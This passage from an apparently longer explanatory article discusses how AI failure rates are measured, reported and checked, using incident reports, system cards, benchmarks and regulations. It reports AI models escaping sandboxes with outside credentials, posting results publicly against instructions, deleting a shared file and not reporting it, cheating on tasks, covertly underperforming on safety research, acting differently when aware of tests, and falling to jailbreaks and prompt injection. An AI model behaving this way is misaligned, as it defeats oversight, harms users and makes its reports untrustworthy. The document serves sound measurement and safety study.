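The monitor can also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, warns that such monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. If the training monitor caught every real case but also flagged 0.2% of acceptable summaries, the true rates would be 1.95% for Sol and 0.07% for Astra. Sol's rate would then be 28 times Astra's instead of eight times. If the monitor instead missed a larger share of Astra's cases than of Sol's, the true ratio would be smaller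 than the measured one.

### Failures that appeared only in long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published two months earlier, describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. In one case, the model posted its results on a public website after staff had told it to post them only to an internal channel.

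The length of the tasks alone could explain part of this. If one action in 10,000 is unacceptable, a test task with ten actions has a 0.1% chance of containing one, while a task with 2,000 actions has an 18% chance. But OpenAI also observed that this model often kept trying when it met an obstacle, while earlier models usually stopped. A per-action failure rate measured in short tests would therefore have been too low for long tasks.

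OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, changed the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious failures of the safeguards.

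That is encouraging, but OpenAI did not give the number of incidents or tasks, before or after the changes. A reader cannot apply the rule of three to several weeks without a failure, because that could mean 50 tasks or 50,000. OpenAI also tested the safeguards by replaying the incidents that had shaped them, which is a form of double dipping.

### Under-reporting and detection bias

Suppose people use a system $N$ times and it fails at a rate $r$. If someone notices a share $d$ of the failures and reports a share $q$ of those, the expected number of reports is

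$$N \times r \times d \times q.$$

If an airline receives 12 complaints in June and 24 in July about fare rules its chatbot invented, the chatbot may have become worse, but it may also have served twice as many customers, or the airline may have added a complaint button. Better detection can also make a safer system look worse. If staff find 1% of one chatbot's 1,000 failures and half of another's 100, they will report ten failures for the first and 50 for the second.

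A developer that publishes many incidents may be looking harder for them than its competitors are. For example, Transformer reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, considered it a good sign that OpenAI had detected misbehaviour and disclosed it in its reports on GPT-5.6.

Some kinds of failure can also be easier to detect than others. The model that posted publicly was trying to announce its results, so people were bound to notice. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, models may have left their test environments for other reasons without anyone finding out. If so, the known cases would make misbehaviour look more open than it is.

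Developers sometimes do not publish failures they know about. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They counted roughly 18,000 posts across several websites. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, which it had treated as a research matter and not a security incident. A list of incidents could count the whole episode once or count each of the 18,000 posts separately.

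Delays in discovering and publishing incidents also make the most recent months look better than they were. The model that added unrelated instructions did so on 18 July, but OpenAI didn't discover it until 9 August and published it on 16 September. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists other incidents that OpenAI had discovered on 25 May, 114 days before publication. OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within about six working days. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, the company described the six reports as an initial set, not a full account of the cases it knew about.

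Researchers can estimate under-reporting if they have a second source. Estimates for road crashes draw on insurance data and a national telephone survey as well as police reports. Suppose the airline's customers report 100 wrong answers, a random audit finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The customers reported a fifth of the failures the audit found, so if they reported the same share of all failures, there were about 500. This works only if customers were no more likely to report the failures the audit found than to report other failures. Lists of AI incidents often draw on the same news stories, so they would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

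### Incident databases and company filings

Public databases collect incidents from many companies, mostly through the news. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) describes a system that searches the world's mainstream media every day. One of the system's entries, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), reports that multiple developers lost data but omits the number of uses, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The AI Incident Database, a separate project, had reached entry 1697 by September 2026. That entry concerns a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman. The harm came from how a person used the system, so the entry would not count as a failure if failures were defined by wrong outputs.

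Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how many known AI incidents appear in companies' own filings to investors. They took 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the US. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following 12 months.

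| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A directly related legal consequence | 3 |
| Only general language about such risks | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The companies specifically identified only 1.3% of the incidents (95% interval 0.4% to 3.3%). General warnings were common, but only 84 of the 278 matched both the technology and the harm in the incident. Most of the few incidents that companies disclosed had large financial effects or led to legal action. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors about $478 million for Cruise.

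This does not show that the companies broke any rules. They have to tell investors about events that would matter to an investment decision, and many AI incidents would not. Chincholikar and Chawla also stress that their sample is selective, since it includes only publicised incidents for which the database named an organisation that matched a listed US company. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents. The 1.3% is the share of these known incidents that appeared in the filings, and the study cannot estimate how many incidents never reached the database.

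The main result changed little under variations in the method. The share of incidents without a substantive disclosure stayed between 92.5% and 99.0%, including when the five companies with the most incidents were left out. Anyone who used company filings to count AI failures would therefore miss nearly all the publicly known ones.

### Kinds of failure that no test was looking for

Incident reports are much better at revealing new kinds of failure. A single confirmed case shows that a failure is possible, even if nobody knows how many times the system was used. A test can only count failures that its designers or graders can recognise, but a user who loses a database will notice even if nobody anticipated it.

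In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that on one page, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, intended for the Philadelphia police. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Someone listing possible failures in advance would have been very unlikely to include this one, although a test for it is easy to write now.

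Developers can also search their records for failures that nobody has reported. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then asking whether ChatGPT had caused this. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain misbehaviour. This method helps reviewers find new problems faster, but the share of failures among the conversations they read would overestimate the failure rate in ordinary use unless they reweighted the conversations, as in importance sampling.

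After an incident reveals a new kind of failure, the developer can define it and estimate its rate from a random sample of past use. Suppose a customer complains that an airline's chatbot promised to hold a seat, which it cannot do. Staff could define what counts as a false promise and check 20,000 random replies from the same version of the chatbot. If they found six false promises, the estimated rate would be 0.03% of replies.

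## How rates are published and how the reports are checked

Developers of large AI models usually publish failure rates in a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and their results. A card can run to more than 200 pages, so many readers get its figures from a news story or a summary, which can easily leave out what a percentage refers to or the conditions under which it was measured.

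### Failure figures for current models

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives several figures from Anthropic's tests. In one test, Anthropic deliberately weakened the barriers of a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and gave Mythos 5.2 more than 1,800 tasks inside it. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside the sandbox. The model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios.

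The definition, unit and approximate sample size are published, so a reader can calculate an interval. If the scenarios were independent and each was run once, about 56 failures in 1,800 give a 95% interval of 2.4% to 4.0%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 3.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The older Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 had rates of 21% and 39%, differences far too large to be due to chance. These rates don't measure failure in ordinary work, where few tasks require an escape.

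It also matters which product a failure rate describes. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards. When those safeguards block a request about hacking or biology, an older model answers instead. Fable customers therefore get some replies from a model with a different failure rate.

The next table lists the 3.1% with other figures for current models. The 43% also comes from Anthropic's card, which is quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figures for OpenAI's and Google's models come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website where the AI safety company Gray Swan publishes its own tests of many developers' models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

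| Model | Figure | What the testers counted | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Use of files or login details outside a weakened sandbox | Scenario |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Awareness of a test that affected a choice | Audit transcript |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Cheating on a task | Run, averaged over 25 scenarios |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | Jailbreaks that got help with chemical weapons | Attempt |
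| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Cheating on a task | Run, averaged over 25 scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | Jailbreaks that got help with chemical weapons | Attempt |

Readers can use Gray Swan's figures to compare Astra and Neon, because both models took the same tests. But Astra's 0.8% and Mythos's 3.1% have different definitions, units and inputs, so comparing them doesn't show which model is safer.

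The 43% for Mythos is the share of transcripts judged to show that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. It is not a failure rate, but it affects how much weight the other figures for Mythos deserve. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, with scores of 6 or more counted in the share. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

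cheema argues that Anthropic's card gives little or no idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. That is a fair complaint. If Mythos 5.2 stayed in the sandbox partly because it suspected a test, the fall from 21% to 3.1% overstates the improvement in real use. The 43% does not tell readers how much to adjust for this.

### What 0.8% from 25 scenarios can support

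Astra's 0.8% is the lowest score in Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check by cheating instead of doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Each model is tested on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. At least some scenarios probably had several variants, which would mean more than 125 runs per model. If every scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs, and each cheating run would add 0.8 percentage points to the score. Every score would then be a multiple of 0.8%, but GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%.

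The interval Faisal gives for Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, is a better guide to the test's precision. It is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, however many runs there actually were. In 140 runs, Astra's score of 0.8% would mean one cheating run, with a 95% upper bound of about 3.4% on its rate, and Opus 5.5 would have about six cheating runs. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, so the test is only weak evidence that Astra cheats less than Opus 5.5. Gray Swan could perhaps get a firmer answer by comparing the two models scenario by scenario. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, which is too high for chance to explain its gap from the other two.

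An average over only 25 scenarios also depends heavily on each one. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario.

Gray Swan argues that even low rates matter because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate "very close to 0%". At 0.8% per chance, an agent with 20 independent chances a day would cheat on about 15% of days. The real figure could be much lower or higher, since Gray Swan wrote the scenarios rather than sampling them from real working days.

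Units also change when figures are copied from one page to another. Gray Swan defines the rate as the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal reports it as the share of scenarios, saying that Astra cheated in 0.8% of them, which is impossible because there were 25 scenarios and a single one would be 4%.

Faisal also reports that prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material that the model reads, succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which would be 14.1 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* instead gives the share of cases in which an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks, which makes sense as a unit. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 17% of the time against Nemotron and about 0.15% of the time against Google's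 Gemini 4 Argon, whose rate within 15 attacks was 2.3%.

One of Gray Swan's public contests shows how much a failure rate can depend on whether it is measured per message or per person. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break the safeguards of various models. They succeeded with 2.8% of the messages, but 26% of the people succeeded at least once. A company worried about the volume of harmful output would want the first figure, but the second is more relevant if a single success could be disastrous.

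### Checking one tester against another

Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both score 4.1% on the Gray Swan benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) uses a different benchmark and reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. Both results can be right, because the two benchmarks use different tasks. Anyone who saw only one result would draw too strong a conclusion about how the models compare.

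Fable 5.2's cheating was also very uneven, with a rate close to zero in almost every environment and many cheating runs in only two. peralice read some of those runs and at first thought the grader had made mistakes, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the code did. A human reviewer who read only the descriptions could have wrongly overruled the grader.

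Developers also correct their own reports. Two days after publishing its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic issued a list of changes. It had put the wrong model's name on several figures and had listed the setting for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark as "max effort" instead of "high effort". These errors are small, but a failure rate applies only to a particular model with particular settings, so anyone repeating the test needs both to be right. A dated list of corrections lets readers see which version of a figure they have.

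### A difference without a known cause

Some of the most useful published figures compare the same model under two conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* described a test of GPT-6 Astra on matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI called it capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The model did not say that it was doing worse work. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

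Even so, describing the tasks as safety research probably lowered Astra's performance on them. OpenAI chose the descriptions, so the difference is unlikely to come from some hidden feature of the users who ask for safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so the safety versions probably weren't just harder. In Salmon's terms, the description is statistically relevant to success, and here it also seems to be a cause.

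The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. If the graded items were independent, a tester would need about 500 in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the tester would need more.

The two rates also can't explain any single failure. Astra left 90% of the items unfinished in the safety condition and 84% in the other. Only about one in 15 of the unfinished safety items is beyond the number the other condition would predict, and the rates do not show which ones.

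An overall success rate would have hidden the problem. If 5% of a company's tasks were safety research, Astra would complete 15.7% of all items instead of 16%, a difference nobody would notice. OpenAI found that the drop on safety research was associated with the model's ethical doubts and grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Researchers can use these findings to look for the mechanism, but until they find it, they can only tell which other kinds of work are affected by testing each one.

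Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used the same approach on a much larger scale, with 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In some of the experiments, agents saw a teammate's cheat, and only its label varied. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", and most also copied one labeled "rejected". Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem with no teammate's work to copy. Their rate was 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record.

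These experiments show that a report should say whether an agent worked alone, although they do not explain what happens inside the models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a cheat accepted. A rate from tests of a model working alone could be accurate for that setting but far too low for the same model in a team.

peralice applied the method to evaluation awareness by adding one sentence to the start of a task, to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment that peralice chose because an earlier experiment had given the most telling result there, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. It is nevertheless the kind of estimate that cheema wants from Anthropic,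 and a developer could repeat it across a whole set of tests.

### Success rates and relative changes

A success rate close to 100% can make a large relative change in the failure rate look small. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gave a harmless response to 97.84% of requests that broke the rules, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rates were about 2.2% and 0.8%, so Mythos Preview failed nearly three times as often.

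The same summary lists changes to the test since earlier cards. Anthropic had added a category for illegal substances, split one category in two and merged two others. An overall rate depends on the mix of categories, so the rates of a new and an old model are comparable only if both were run on the same version of the test.

Relative changes cause a similar problem. On a test of finding known security flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Help Net Security describes this as a 10.2% relative increase. It is also a rise of 8.3 percentage points and a 44% fall in the share of flaws missed. All three figures are correct, and a reader who has both original percentages can calculate any of them.

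A relative change is much less informative without the original rates. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. On its own, that could describe a fall from 20% to 10%, but the rates in the simulation described earlier were 0.135% and 0.063%. OpenAI also reports that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than Sol's. If a grader misses more of Astra's failures for this reason, the fall in flags may be partly due to missed failures.

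Very small percentages also need a unit because the rate can change greatly with what is counted. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic reports one kind of failure in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task, so the rate per task could be much higher.

### Words in place of numbers

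Developers often state the likelihood of the most serious risks in words rather than numbers. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. In four supporting claims, it rates the same possibility as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on different grounds, such as experience with earlier models.

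These words describe how confident Anthropic is about a fact, not how often a model fails. A model either has such a misalignment or does not, and counting conversations would not directly give the probability that it does. Words may be the honest choice when nobody can defend a precise number, but a reader can't combine "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" the way they could combine numbers. For example, if two independent lines of evidence each cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of ten, together they would cut the odds by a factor of a hundred.

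Changes in wording are hard to interpret too. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes the alignment risk from Fable 5 as "very low". For the 5.2 models, the company assesses the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as "low". A reader can tell that the risk has risen, but not by how much.

Medicine has tried to solve this problem by giving the words fixed meanings. In the European Union, package leaflets for medicines use five terms for the frequency of side effects.

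| Term | Patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

On this scale, Mythos's 3.1% would be "common", Astra's 0.8% "uncommon" and the airline's 0.06% "rare". The definitions help leaflet writers use these words consistently, but patients take them to mean much higher risks. Knapp, Raynor and Berry tested this in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (2004). They told some patients taking statins to lower cholesterol that constipation was a "common" side effect, and told others that it affected 2.5% of people. The first group put the risk at 34% on average, and the second at 8%. For pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation, the estimates were 18% among patients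 told it was "rare" and 2.1% among those told it affected 0.04%.

Numbers therefore worked much better than words, though even patients who were given the exact figure overestimated the risk. If a developer calls a failure "very rare", many readers will probably imagine something far more frequent than 1 in 10,000, while others may think it practically never happens. Printing the number is safer, and adding a count such as "about 6 in 10,000 replies" to the percentage may help people who find small percentages hard to judge.

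### What standards and laws ask for

The most detailed official guidance on such reports in the United States is NIST's AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, but also for people who use the results to decide what to buy. Its last group of practices covers statistical analysis, data sharing and "qualified claims", which are claims stated with their limits.

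Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several of these practices. Testers should allow for random variation in both the model's answers and the choice of test questions, which NIST treats mathematically in its companion publication AI 800-3. They should also recognise that a statistical analysis may leave out other factors that affect the result, such as prompt format. The draft recommends that they consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. It also lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice, which lets outsiders apply a different definition of failure or check the grader.

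The European Union's AI Act requires accuracy figures only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires the instructions for such a system to declare its level of accuracy and the measures used. Article 13 requires them to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect this accuracy. Neither article requires a sample size or an interval, so "97% accurate" could come from a test of 100 cases or 100,000. The requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

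American state laws on the largest models focus on incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

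The incidents that must be reported under SB 53 are extreme, such as a loss of control over a model that results in injury or death. A chatbot that invents fare rules would never qualify. A report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, but it need not say how much people had used the model. From 2027, the California office will publish a yearly summary of the reports with the names removed. Readers could learn of new kinds of failure from the summary, but they will need usage figures from another source to calculate a failure rate.

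None of these rules determines what rate is too high. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Anthropic for not saying what number would trigger one of its thresholds. A developer that sets the limit after seeing the result can always choose one that the model meets. An airline could avoid this by deciding before the test to withdraw its chatbot if the upper bound on its rate of false promises is above, say, 0.2%.

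### How often reports meet these standards

Intervals and statistical tests are still uncommon in research on language models. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The survey covered academic benchmarks, so the share for developers' system cards may differ. It also did not check whether the intervals were correct. An interval that treats 1,000 answers to 100 prompts as 1,000 independent tests would have counted as an uncertainty estimate, even though it may be much too narrow.

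The Princeton researchers think that an average with an interval is still not enough. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and calculated twelve measures of reliability under four headings:

- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness to reworded instructions, changed data formats and technical faults
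- predictability, or whether the agent's confidence matches its success
- safety, which covers how often the agent breaks set rules and how much harm results

Each task was run five times to measure consistency. Repeating the tasks shows whether an agent's failures are concentrated in a few of them, as GPT-6.2 Astra's were in *Humanity's First Exam*, or could happen on any task. A company can prevent failures by keeping certain tasks away from the agent, but only if the failures are concentrated in those tasks.

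Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while an overall score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when someone worded the same request differently. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used few benchmarks. The models are now at least a year old, so the study does not show how reliable current models are, though its method would still work on them.

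The study also found that mistakes in a benchmark can distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. Some answer keys in τ-bench, a customer service test, were wrong, so an agent that was confident in a correct answer looked overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, predictability improved for almost every agent.

In transcripts from the same test, the most frequent violation in all the models was a wrong charge or refund. A single accuracy score would not have shown this. The Princeton researchers therefore want reports to give the severity of failures as well as their number, and to say whether a person will check the agent's work. They suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

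### Rewriting "0% failures"

Suppose the airline claims on its website that its chatbot had "0% failures" in testing. The figure comes from a test on 3,000 customer messages, in which an AI grader found no reply with an invented fare rule. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but only if the grader never missed a failure.

To check the grader, staff gave it 60 wrong replies from earlier versions of the chatbot, and it flagged 57. Its estimated sensitivity is 95%, but with so few examples the true figure could be as low as 86%. The airline can allow for both kinds of uncertainty by giving each half of the permitted 5% chance of error. With 97.5% confidence, the rate of failures that the grader would flag is at most

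$$\frac{-\ln 0.025}{3{,}000} \approx 0.123\%.$$

Dividing by the lowest plausible sensitivity gives

$$\frac{0.123\%}{0.86} \approx 0.14\%.$$

The airline can then replace "0% failures" with this:

> We tested version 4.1 of our chatbot, with the instructions and settings that customers use, on 3,000 messages. We drew them at random from all English messages in October 2026 and generated one reply to each. We counted a reply as a failure if it stated a fare rule we do not have. An AI grader found no failures. In a separate check, it recognised 57 of 60 wrong replies from earlier versions. Allowing for failures that the grader may have missed, we are 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.14%, or about 1 reply in 700. At 200,000 replies a month, that would be fewer than 290 wrong replies. We chose the definition and the sample size before the test, and did not use these messages to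 develop the chatbot or to choose between versions. The result does not cover other languages, other kinds of mistake or deliberate attempts to mislead the chatbot. We will repeat the test whenever we change the model or its instructions.
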